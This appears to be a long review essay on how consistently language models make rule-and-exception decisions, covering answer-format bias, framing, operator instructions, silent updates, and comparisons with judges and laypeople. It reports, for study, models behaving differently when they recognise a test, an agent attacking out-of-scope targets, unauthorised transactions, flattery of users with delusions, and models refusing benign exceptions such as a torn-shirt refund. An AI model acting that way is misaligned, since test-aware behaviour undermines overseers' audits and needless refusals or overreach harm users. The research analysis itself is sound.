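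Someone can coherently reject both statements by holding that the robbery is permissible but not required. Elkins and Chun had two people read 198 responses to check for this position, and only one response took it. But the coders accepted only 63 of the 102 responses that the measure had counted as endorsements, which is a bigger problem. In 25 of the other 39, the model's written reasoning opposed the action that its agree-or-disagree answer had endorsed.

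After correction for this, endorsement across all the models was 34 percent for "should" and 26 percent for "should not", a much smaller gap than the raw figures for some groups suggest. Much of the instability therefore seems to be in the box the model ticks rather than in its written reasoning. It still affects an applicant if the office's software reads only the box.

Elkins and Chun also report that the small models reached 100 percent endorsement for statements like "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". These statements change the goal and add a condition as well as a negation, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of negation alone.

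### Taking a yes-or-no answer apart

A model that answers "no" to both a question and its flipped version may be biased toward the word "no", toward whichever option comes last in the prompt, or toward rejecting whatever someone proposes. Each bias would need a different remedy, and comparing the two answers can't show which one is responsible.

Huang's *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates the components of yes-no bias using 1.35 million calls to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Most of the twenty dilemmas come from Cheung, Maier and Lieder. In each, one option breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other follows the rule, which makes many of the dilemmas questions about whether to make an exception.

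The basic unit is a pair of questions, such as "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", about breaking the rule. Let p₁ be the chance that the model favours breaking the rule when "yes" means breaking it, and p₂ the chance when "no" means breaking it. Then:

bias = p₁ − p₂

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

A model that answers "no" 90 percent of the time to both questions has p₁ = 0.1 and p₂ = 0.9. Its bias is −0.8 and its stance is 0, so its answers show no view on the dilemma. A model that approves 90 percent of the time and opposes 10 percent of the time has p₁ = p₂ = 0.9, which gives a bias of 0 and a stance of 0.8.

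Huang also varies whether the prompt asks for "yes or no" or "no or yes", to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first and about −0.49 when "no" came first (the second figure is inferred from the published components). The average, −0.70, is the bias due to the word, and half the difference, −0.21, is the bias due to position. So Sonnet 4.5 strongly favored "no" and more weakly favored the last option.

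This still doesn't separate the word "yes" from the act of affirming. Huang separates them with prompts that use neutral labels, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. He creates eight versions by varying whether the question asks about approving or opposing, which letter means yes, and which letter comes first. Each letter and each position means yes in half of the versions, so a preference for "A" or for the first line cancels out. The model's view of the dilemma also cancels out, because affirming "approve" and affirming "oppose" express opposite views. Huang calls the remaining preference for affirming or rejecting as such "verdict attachment."

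| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent bias in the yes/no pair | −0.91 | −0.08 |
| Part that follows the word | −0.70 | −0.03 |
| Part that follows the position | −0.21 | −0.05 |
| Verdict attachment with neutral labels | +0.04 | +0.42 |

An auditor who only flipped the yes/no question would rank Sonnet 4.5 as the worst model in the study and Luna, an OpenAI model, as one of the best. But with neutral labels, Luna affirmed about 71 percent of the time, where a coherent model would affirm exactly half the time. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such preference, and its inconsistency came almost entirely from the surface form of the question. Both models had reasoning switched off. Some of Sonnet 4.5's answers could not be read as a yes or a no, so its figures are less exact than they look.

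If Luna tends to affirm, it should presumably say "yes" too often in the yes/no format, but it didn't. Most likely, a bias against the word "yes" cancelled the tendency to affirm. Alternatively, the preference for affirming may appear only when the model answers with arbitrary labels. Huang found the preference with digits and with plus and minus signs as well as letters, so it isn't specific to "A" and "B", but all of these are arbitrary labels.

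In a further test, Huang's supplement recast the whole question, rather than only switching "approve" to "oppose", so that one version asked about breaking the rule and the other about keeping it. Luna's verdict attachment fell from about +0.4 to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the data no longer excluded zero. A pull toward "no" of −0.29 appeared in the yes/no format, where there had been almost none. Sonnet 4.5's bias grew slightly under the same change, to −0.96. So Sonnet 4.5's strong preference for "no" is well established, while Luna's hidden preference depends on one way of asking the question.

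Sonnet 4.5 also shows that a model can answer identical prompts consistently and still change its verdicts when the presentation changes. When Huang sent it identical prompts two weeks apart, 98.8 percent of its answers were the same.

An average bias near zero can also mean that the dilemmas were too easy. Huang fits a curve in which the chance of favouring an option is

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(stance ± m) ÷ s))

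Here m is how far the framing pushes the model, and s is how gradually it moves from one verdict to the other as its stance changes. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, a perfectly balanced dilemma gets 62 percent under one framing and 38 percent under the other, while a dilemma on which the model has a stance of 0.8 gets 99 and 97 percent. In Huang's data, Gemini 3 Flash had a low average bias mainly because only three of the eighteen dilemmas in the main comparison were close for it. The fit suggests that framing pushes it considerably in close cases. An auditor who tested such a model only on obvious grants and refusals would find it steady and learn little about its exceptions.

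### Free text and averaged forms

Huang argues that the bias lies in the answer format and that an evaluator can measure a model's moral judgment separately. He measured each model's stance in three ways. First, he asked it to rate both courses of action on numerical scales, in 24 variants, and averaged the ratings. Second, he averaged its yes/no answers over flipped pairs, so that the bias cancelled out. Third, he asked it to state in its own words the one course it would take, and used a second model to record which course that was.

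The free-text method produced mostly clear stances that judge models scored consistently. Of 23,035 responses, 97.5 percent committed to a course of action. Two families of judge models agreed on 99.3 percent of the responses that both scored, and they never recorded opposite commitments. For the typical model, the free-text stances correlated at 0.87 with the stances from the ratings and with those from the averaged yes/no answers.

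The correlation of 0.87 is high, which means the methods order the dilemmas similarly from most rule-breaking to most rule-keeping. But about a quarter of the variance is unshared, and a small difference can change the verdict in close cases. The agreement between judges shows that the free-text answers were clear, but Huang never changed the stories, so we can't tell from it whether a model would give the same answer to a reworded one.

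The free-text results of van Nuenen and Sachdeva look much worse, partly because their prompts contained only the post, with no question or instruction. The models often replied with advice, which a classifier then had to force into five categories. Huang's models had to choose between two named courses of action. When the prompt requires a decision, free text seems to be a good way to record it, but a poor way to find out whether the model would have decided unprompted.

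The stable stance is useful to a researcher who wants to know what a model favours, but an applicant gets the verdict from whichever format the office chose. The office could adopt the averaging, for example by asking about every late form twice, with the question worded in opposite ways, and sending the file to a person whenever the answers conflict. This would catch Sonnet 4.5's "no" to everything. It would not help with differences in how applicants tell their stories, since both questions would contain the same letter.

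### Newer models and requested reasoning

Newer models are not reliably steadier. Sonnet 5 had almost none of Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no", but it showed a verdict attachment of +0.26 to +0.32 when the options were labelled "A" and "B". Huang reports that all 23 combinations of model and setting had at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero. With a dozen estimates for each combination, chance alone would produce at least one such bias in nearly half of them, but the biggest biases are far too large to be due to chance. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases when it reasoned at the maximum setting, so large biases are not inevitable.

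Elkins and Chun measured how far each model's endorsement swung across four wordings, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete reversal. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.71, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.18. Larger models scored somewhat lower on average, but the relationship was weak, and the smallest models also ran in a compressed form that may have raised their scores. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the swings.

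Asking a model to reason helps in some cases. In Elkins and Chun's test, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored 0.20 and the other version 0.47. In Huang's test, reasoning cut Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias from −0.91 to about −0.21. Luna's apparent bias stayed near −0.08 at every setting, so an auditor watching only the yes/no pair would have seen no improvement, even though its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.22. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning nearly removed the pull toward the last option but left the pull toward "no" in place.

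Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on their sample for answer formats and found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent, not much below the 22 to 28 percent for the ordinary models. In the three models whose reasoning they could read, verdicts agreed across all three formats 38 percent of the time when the model rechecked its conclusion in every format, and 76 percent when it never did. When one model rechecked its conclusion on a post, the others did so on the same post 85 percent of the time. This suggests that hard cases lead to both the rechecking and the flips, and that the rechecking probably didn't cause the flips.

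Models don't always reason when asked to. At the "low" reasoning setting, Sonnet 5 did no measurable reasoning on 99.1 percent of Huang's calls, and Luna did none on 60.5 percent. An office that turns on this setting to make its decisions about late forms more consistent may get the same quick answers as before.

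## How surroundings and model updates change a model's decisions

In a working office, the applicant's story and the question about it are only a small part of what the model receives. The office's software usually starts with instructions from the operator, the organisation that sets the model up. It then adds earlier messages from the conversation, documents found by searching the archive, and results from any tools the model has used, such as a lookup of past payments.

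Because the verdict depends on all of this text, two copies with identical weights can decide the same case differently. Suppose the housing department tells its copy to help residents get the support they are owed, while the finance department tells its copy to prevent improper payments. The woman with the hospital letter may consistently get her grant from one and a refusal from the other, and to her the copies will seem to have different temperaments.

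Some of a model's surroundings change without anyone deciding that they should. If the software adds the three most similar past cases to each prompt, a refusal that a clerk files on Monday can appear in the prompt for a new case on Tuesday. If a payment lookup fails, the model decides without a record it would have had ten minutes later.

### What the operator's instructions do

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on how the company tested the model, compares models with and without a confirmation policy. The policy is a set of instructions telling the models when to stop and get the user's approval. The models did office work in simulated email, messaging and sales software, on tasks with ambiguous requests and confusing permissions.

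With the policy, the unauthorised-transaction rate fell from 38.0 to 7.4 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and from 6.8 to 4.3 percent for Astra. An auditor who tested Sol without the policy would have badly overestimated the rate for users who have it by default. The same mistake with Astra would have mattered much less.

Astra was much more sensitive to instructions in another test in the same card. The UK's AI Security Institute gave it simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A model can depend little on its instructions in one kind of work and heavily in another, so the office can't rely on a general reputation for steadiness.

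### Reasons to break the rule

Surroundings can also include facts that ought to matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) used 302 dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule, such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law", would bring some benefit. The study then added either a plain statement of the benefit, a vivid description of the suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, or a closer relationship, such as making strangers the decider's family.

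Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. This isn't a fault in itself, since a good clerk also takes circumstances into account, but two results suggest that outsiders would struggle to foresee the shift. A model's strictness on the plain dilemmas did not predict how far the additions would move it, so an office that chooses the strictest model may not get the one that shifts least. Models also differed in which additions moved them most. For most it was the stated benefit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to emotion and relationships.

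Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. The respondents' answers moved by 12.2 points for relationships, 10.5 for suffering and 8.3 for stated benefits. Someone who assumed the models were swayed by the same things as people would probably guess that relationships had the largest effect, which would be wrong for most of the models.

The added text probably did work as reasons, although the study had no control in which it was irrelevant. Because 19 of the 22 models leaned towards keeping the rule, anything that made their answers more random would also have pushed the average towards breaking it. But randomness should have moved the strictest models most, since they had the furthest to go, and they moved about as much as the others.

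### A company's name in the prompt

Hiring tests show that a model's surroundings can change its decision even when they contain no reason for the change. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran paired tests on real résumés, changing only details that suggest the candidate's race or gender, such as the name. All the prompts told the model not to discriminate. With a bare prompt similar to those in earlier researchers' tests, four open models showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

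Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer would include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. They kept the résumés and the warnings against bias the same. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. When given Meta's details and asked for a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points.

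When the three commercial models had to reason before answering, the gap disappeared. It came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everybody under that instruction, so the researchers had to use an older Claude model for that part.)

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained when they deleted it. An outsider could guess the direction of any bias that a new company's prompt would produce, but not its size or whether there would be one. The earlier tests were accurate for bare prompts, but employers don't use bare prompts.

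The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and the prompts still lacked a job description, so the exact numbers may not apply to any current hiring system. An auditor of the grants office should still worry that a simplified test prompt leaves out the details that would have caused problems.

### When the surroundings look like a test

A model may also recognize a tidy prompt as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed twelve models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. The score was the chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, with ties counting half, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did best.

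This shows what models can do when asked, but it is harder to establish whether they do it unasked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could tell test prompts from real ones using the model's internal activations. But this internal difference may not affect what the model does.

Some models write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), adding such remarks to the model's reasoning or removing them changed how often it acted covertly.

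The newest tests have found higher rates of remarks about being tested. Before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Apollo tested a near-final version and found such remarks in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6 percent at Astra's maximum setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because the model remarked on being tested so often and Apollo had little time for testing. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case reported by Anthropic in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

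The rate depends on the test as well as the model. When OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff's records, only 9.6 percent of runs contained such remarks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In the original work, done by a mix of models, the rate was 0.76 percent, so models occasionally treat real users as testers too.

For an auditor, the trouble can be put as arithmetic. Suppose she sends the grants office's model 1,000 invented late forms that it ought to refuse, and it grants 10 of them. The observed rate is 1 percent. In the worst case, the model never makes an improper grant when it recognises a test. All 10 grants then came from the runs in which it did not, and the rate to expect in real use is:

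observed rate ÷ (1 − share of runs in which the model recognised the test)

If the model recognised the test in half the runs, the real rate is 2 percent, which she could accept, but if it did so in 95 percent of them, the real rate is 20 percent.

She can't measure that share from the transcripts alone, because a model often recognizes a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports results from a method that uses the model's internal signals as well as its text. Signs of recognition appeared in about 29 percent of transcripts. Of individual turns, 6.5 percent showed recognition only in the internal signals, 1.1 percent showed it in the text, and another 9.4 percent were unclear. Someone reading only the text would have caught about one in seven of the turns that clearly showed recognition.

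OpenAI tried to check whether Astra's good results came from recognising that it was being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53 percent fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI left out tasks where either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra received about 57 percent fewer flags than Sol. This is decent evidence that recognition stated in the reasoning did not produce the improvement, but the check could not detect recognition that the models left unstated.

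The worst case may also be far from the usual one. In experiments on open models, adding or removing remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers, according to the same review of the Apollo work. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal signals of recognising a test, it saw modest increases in some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly going along with harmful instructions. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two readings. The model may behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests, or asking "is this a test?" may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would also ask this with real users. He thinks it should be fairly easy to find out which reading is right.

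Recognizing a test can even make a model look worse than it is. In the hacking exercises, Astra often considered that its surroundings were simulated, sometimes correctly. If it attacked only because it could tell nothing was real, the exercises overstate the danger. The institute could not yet say whether this was the case, and it noted that other developers' models had wrongly called parts of their surroundings simulated before taking out-of-scope actions in real incidents.

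All of this evidence is about harmful or dishonest behaviour, and waiving a deadline is neither. Any claim that a model applies the deadline more strictly when the applicant is called Jane Doe would be a guess. The auditor can't rule out an effect from the name, though, and she doesn't know which way to correct for it.

### The same name, a different model

An audit can also go out of date. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects its behaviour and is not publicly disclosed. The provider may have changed the weights, a safety filter, its hidden instructions to the model, or the rule that sends some requests to a cheaper model.

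A model can change while its product name stays the same, so users can miss even announced changes. In the nineteen months from May 2024 to late 2025, DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat", about one every two months. DeepSeek published notes on them, but an office that had the name in its software and didn't read the notes would have used about six different models between annual audits.

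Abraham and Bucknall looked at nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven published numerical safety results, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one that produced those results. Six had terms of service that either restricted benchmarking explicitly or contained restrictions that might cover it. One person scored the companies from public documents, and a co-author checked the evidence.

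A model's behaviour can also depend on whether people reach it through a website or an API. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, had another model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT. They ran the conversations on the website, which the public uses, and through the API, the software interface that most auditors use. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour, such as flattery or agreement with delusions, through the API as on the website. With GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the website showed more bad behaviour. Auditors therefore can't assume that API results consistently overstate or understate bad behaviour on the website.

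When the team tested GPT-5 through the same API address in August and again in October 2025, its behaviour reversed. There were only fourteen conversations for each combination of model and channel. The address ended in "latest", so users could expect the model behind it to change, but they couldn't tell when or how much.

Essay grading gives a better idea of how large a change to expect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared older and newer versions of models that score essays from Brazil's national school-leaving exam. All five version changes shifted how severely the model graded by more than chance would explain, and the direction varied even within one model family. The researchers had predicted that severity would drift and agreement scores would stay the same, but agreement changed too. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it rose by about 0.04 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 and fell by about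 0.11 from 4.5 to 4.6. For the grants office, such an update would be like moving every file overnight from lenient Official A to harsh Official C, or the reverse.

A version number may not identify the system an auditor tested, because the provider can change the filters or hidden instructions around the model. Huang counts both the model's version and the date it answered as part of the system he measured. If an auditor finds that a model waives 4 percent of late forms, that result describes one version, under one set of instructions, in one month. Pinning the version and keeping records help, where the provider allows it.

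### Watched judges

People also behave differently when observed. The Polish judges in the exam had examiners to impress, and a clerk will probably follow the handbook while an auditor is watching. But the clerk generally knows whether anyone is watching, whereas a model has only the text to go on and can wrongly conclude that it is being watched or that it isn't. The auditor can also avoid the effect of her presence by checking files the clerk closed before he knew about her. The office's logs of its model's decisions would serve the same purpose for as long as the office uses that version of the model.

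People's decisions also change slowly, as far as anyone has measured. Federal judges mostly kept their relative harshness from one two-year period to the next, and fingerprint examiners were almost as consistent with their own earlier decisions after seven months as after a few days. A judge's decisions can change abruptly, for instance when the Supreme Court loosens the rules, but such rulings are public, and so is the replacement of a judge who retires.

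An applicant writes to the grants office rather than to a particular clerk, and may never learn that the clerk who used to accept hospital letters has left. But clerks leave one at a time, and the others can tell the new one how the office treats hospital letters.

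## People and models deciding the same cases

An auditor can also give the same files to the clerks and the model, so that any difference between their decisions comes from the deciders or from how the auditor questioned them. Researchers have done this with refunds, war crimes and disability claims, among other things. Most report that models keep to the rule more than people do and that models' answers vary less. These findings are connected, because a decider who always refuses to make an exception gives the same answer every time.

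### A torn shirt and a bag of flour

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, gave ten short scenarios to 303 people in the United States and to thirteen models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Each scenario stated a rule and a reason to break it. In one, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that was torn when it arrived. Most of the people (72.7 percent) would process the return, but the models mostly refused, one on the grounds that the shirt was not in its original condition.

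The researchers wrote each scenario at six levels of severity. In one, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake won't pay more than $10, and the cheapest bag costs from $10.01 to $25. At $10.01, 92.3 percent of people would buy it. In another, a pizza shop delivers only within ten miles. At 10.01 miles, 59.6 percent of people would deliver, and at 25 miles, 90.6 percent refused. The models refused almost as often at the mildest level as at the worst. People refused significantly less often than the OpenAI models in all sixty combinations of scenario and level, than the Claude models in 58, than the Llama models in 55 and than the Gemini models in 48.

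Anyone who has seen this result can easily predict the models by guessing "refuse" every time. Guessing that a person will refund the torn shirt is right only 73 percent of the time, and two people picked at random would disagree about it 40 percent of the time (2 × 0.727 × 0.273). But a customer who has never dealt with a model will probably go by his own sense of fairness and expect a refund, because most people would give one. He will then mispredict the model, even though the same guess would be right about most clerks.

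People's refusals followed severity less consistently than the published graphs suggest. DiSorbo and colleagues rearranged the severity levels afterwards so that people's refusal rates always fall from one level to the next. People refused a student paper half an hour late more often than one six and a half hours late, and an applicant with an SAT score of 690 more often than one with 490. Each level had only about fifty answers, so chance could explain these results. The rearrangement doesn't affect the comparison with the models at each level.

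The wording of the questions is a bigger worry. In all ten scenarios, "yes" makes the exception and "no" keeps the rule, and Huang and others found that some models lean towards "no" whatever it means. DiSorbo and colleagues never reversed a question, for example by asking "Do you turn the customer away?", so their figures can't separate strictness about rules from a bias towards answering "no". Strictness probably explains more of the result, since models are also strict in experiments that ask for a legal ruling.

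It's also unclear that the people were right. The participants risked nothing by being generous. 79.1 percent of them would immediately give food stamps to a family one dollar over the income limit, which could get a real welfare officer into trouble. DiSorbo and colleagues accept that professionals may keep closer to policy than laypeople do, and that some organisations want rigidity, such as those for which an exception has serious legal consequences.

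### Teaching a model to bend

DiSorbo and colleagues tried to make the models more flexible by telling them to apply an ethical theory. GPT-4o refused to buy the $10.01 flour under each of three theories. Under consequentialism, which judges an act by its results, the model wrote that the friend might be upset at paying more than she had said. Under deontology, which judges an act by whether it respects duties, it wrote that her instruction created a duty. Under virtue ethics, which judges an act by the character it expresses, it wrote that buying the flour would be a minor breach of integrity.

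The instruction changed the justification much more than the decision. Under virtue ethics, GPT-4o's refusal rate still differed significantly from people's in all but two combinations of scenario and level, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did in all but eight. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step slightly reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's, from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

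Fine-tuning, which changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a set of examples, worked much better. DiSorbo and colleagues used the participants' answers as the examples, either the "yes" or "no" alone or with the person's explanation. The table gives the average gap between the models' refusal rates and people's, in percentage points.

| | No extra training | Trained on yes/no answers | Trained on answers with explanations |
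|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.6 | 29.3 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 16.2 | 21.9 |

The explanations were critical only for GPT-4o, though DiSorbo and colleagues call them critical without that limit. Gemini did slightly better without them. The two GPT-4o figures are also not fully comparable, because OpenAI's platform rejected many of the training sets. The yes/no figure comes from four scenarios with 303 examples each, and the explanation figure from five scenarios with 50 examples each.

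The training also carried over to new cases. When the researchers trained a model on one scenario and tested it on the others, the gap was 23.6 points for GPT-4o and 15.8 for Gemini. To check whether the models had simply learned to say "yes" more often, they shuffled the severity levels and compared the models with people again. The match was much worse, so the models had learned something about which violations people consider minor.

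A customer may not want a single decider to match a crowd closely. A model that refunds the torn shirt 72.7 percent of the time matches the participants' rate exactly, but a customer who asks it twice may get two different answers. Among people, much of that split may come from some clerks who would nearly always give the refund and others who would nearly always refuse. Training a model on their pooled answers turns their disagreement into random variation in the model's own answers. At temperature zero, DiSorbo and colleagues' fine-tuned models tended to either always refuse or never refuse at a given level, while staying far more lenient overall than models that weren't fine-tuned. For the torn shirt, this would mean giving every customer a refund, as the majority would.

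### Federal judges and a formalist

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case, repeating an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who took part in the same experiment resembled GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of prompt to make the model behave more like the judges, but none worked.

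Each of the four versions had only about eight of the 31 judges, so a few unusual judges could have shaped the result. Posner has since described the effect on the judges more modestly. In an April 2026 lecture, he presented sympathy as influencing judges at the margins, according to the University of Chicago Law School's report *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

The second experiment, *Silicon Formalism*, compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the case they decided, a passenger is injured in an accident while getting a lift from a friend and sues, and the court has to decide which of two states' laws governs the claim. Posner and Saran varied whether the court had to apply a rule or a standard, how sympathetic the parties were, and where the accident happened, according to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* GPT-5 gave the legally correct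 answer every time, compared with 52 percent of the time for the judges. Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors.

With only two possible answers, 52 percent is close to chance. One explanation is that the judges ignored the law, and another is that "legally correct" is the wrong measure. A rule that applies the law of the place of the accident leaves one right answer. A flexible standard might instead apply the law of the state with the closest connection to the dispute, which requires the judge to weigh the facts. If she gives some weight to whether the passenger will be compensated, she may be using the discretion that the standard gives her. Posner and Saran acknowledge this, and use "error" to mean only a departure from the law on its surface reading, which may still be lawful under a standard.

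This defence can't cover all the departures, because the judges also departed from the law when they had a firm rule to apply. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of them made mistakes of fact or law, as Posner said in the lecture. Federal judges usually have clerks to research technical questions like this one, so they may do better at work than they did in the experiment.

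Posner suspects that models are formalists because they learn from the formal reasoning in published opinions, which he calls the "official story" of law, and not from the motives and pressures behind it. Law students learn from much the same material. He and Saran also argue that GPT-4o is a bad judge because it decided as students do, and presumably nobody thinks students are better judges than professionals. That argument is too broad, because students could be worse at most of a judge's work and still be better at ignoring whether a war criminal is likeable.

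GPT-4o's formalism makes its rulings clearly easier to predict than the judges'. A lawyer who has read the precedents can predict them, but to predict a judge's ruling, the lawyer also needs to know how the defendant will come across and how much the judge will care.

### Law or justice

In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against fairness in the particular case. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by justice.

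The same model can be very strict or very lenient depending on its instructions, so "strict" doesn't quite describe these models. If the grants office writes "apply the handbook", the woman with the hospital letter gets nothing. If it writes "do what is fair", she gets her grant, but so might anyone with a sad story, regardless of the deadline. An auditor can learn a lot about this model's exceptions by reading one line of its instructions.

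Katz and Zamir found that asking the models for reasons or supplying precedents had little effect, although both affected people. Telling the models to consider how sympathetic a party was, or asking them to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, made them somewhat less formalistic. The result on precedents differs from Posner and Saran's, but precedent was the law that GPT-4o had to apply in the war crimes case. A model that is already following a rule may be little affected by further examples of it.

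Some responses to a request for an exception fall between granting and refusing it. A clerk might, for example, accept a late form but delay the payment by a week. *AI and the Law*, an account of Katz's research, describes experiments on contracts in which one side runs into genuine hardship. People sometimes waived their rights, and some shared the loss. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss, and it treated strict enforcement as correct both legally and morally. Studies that allow only yes-or-no answers can't detect whether people and models differ in sharing losses.

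Other research suggests that models understand what rules are for. Suppose a park bans vehicles to reduce noise. An electric wheelchair is arguably a vehicle but makes little noise, while a loud stereo defeats the purpose of the ban but isn't a vehicle. People consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when they judge whether somebody has broken it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules*, a 2025 paper, reports five experiments in which at least some models did the same, even with reworded system prompts and irrelevant instructions.

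This conflicts less with the torn shirt result than it seems to, because the tasks were different. Answering "Did he break the rule?" means interpreting the rule, whereas answering "Do you process the return?" means acting for a company whose policy the model has just read. A model could know that the shirt policy exists to stop people returning clothes they have damaged themselves, and still refuse the customer.

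Whether a model looks strict also depends on which people it is compared with. Disability boards in Poland decide whether someone needs constant or long-term care because they can't meet their "basic life needs", and experts have to interpret the phrase for themselves. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave invented case descriptions to 18 physicians, 17 psychologists and seven models. The models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did, and mostly took "basic life needs" to mean survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social life.

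The models appear harsher than the psychologists and about as strict as the physicians. The size of the gap is uncertain because the experts were a small group of volunteers. Wodziński and colleagues also found no significant link, among either the experts or the models, between their ratings of a person's functioning and their decisions to grant support. Knowing the expert's rating would therefore have done little to help a family predict the decision, though a sample this small could miss a moderate link.

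### One model against a crowd

Katz and Zamir report that models show far less noise than people. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges on two invented cases, one of rape and one of violence, and reports that the models' prison terms also varied much less than the judges'.

The spread among 123 judges combines level, pattern and occasion noise, while 123 reruns of one model would contain only occasion noise.

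The three grants officials show how misleading the comparison can be. Their total noise² was 3.11, of which 0.44 remained after subtracting level noise. Suppose all of the 0.44 is occasion noise, and a model's reruns on the same files have a variance of 1. The model's variance is then about a third of the office's, but more than twice that of the typical official in it.

A retest like the one given to the fingerprint examiners would show whether a model is more consistent than a person. But DiSorbo and colleagues showed each person each scenario only once, so we can't tell from their study how many would have given the same answer a month later.

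For the woman with the late form, it is fair to compare one model with many officials, as long as the office uses one model with one set of instructions. She gets whichever official is on duty in an office staffed by people, so she faces the whole 3.11 there and only 1 in the office that uses the model. But if she wants to know whether she'd be treated the same in the next city, where the office may have bought a different model, the fair comparison is between many people and many models.

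Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*. They asked 26 models, twenty times each, for the legally reasonable amount of 25 different things, and asked about 250 people the same questions once each. Another 250 people gave the ideal amount instead. The spread in this table is the median distance of the answers from their median.

| | People's median | Models' median | People's spread | Models' spread |
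|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a police traffic stop (minutes) | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Carmaker's profits spent on extra safety (%) | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Chance that a polluting company pollutes again (%) | 50 | 30 | 25 | 10 |
| Wait for a criminal trial (weeks) | 6 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal (days) | 10 | 90 | 8 | 60 |

The spread of answers differed significantly between models and people on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers clustered. Asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, most models answered 24 hours. Many American states set that figure by law, so the models may have been reciting a statute rather than judging what is reasonable. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a variable standard as an invariant rule. The 90 days for detention may also have been recited, since US law gives the government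 90 days to carry out a removal order. On a few questions, the models disagreed more than people did.

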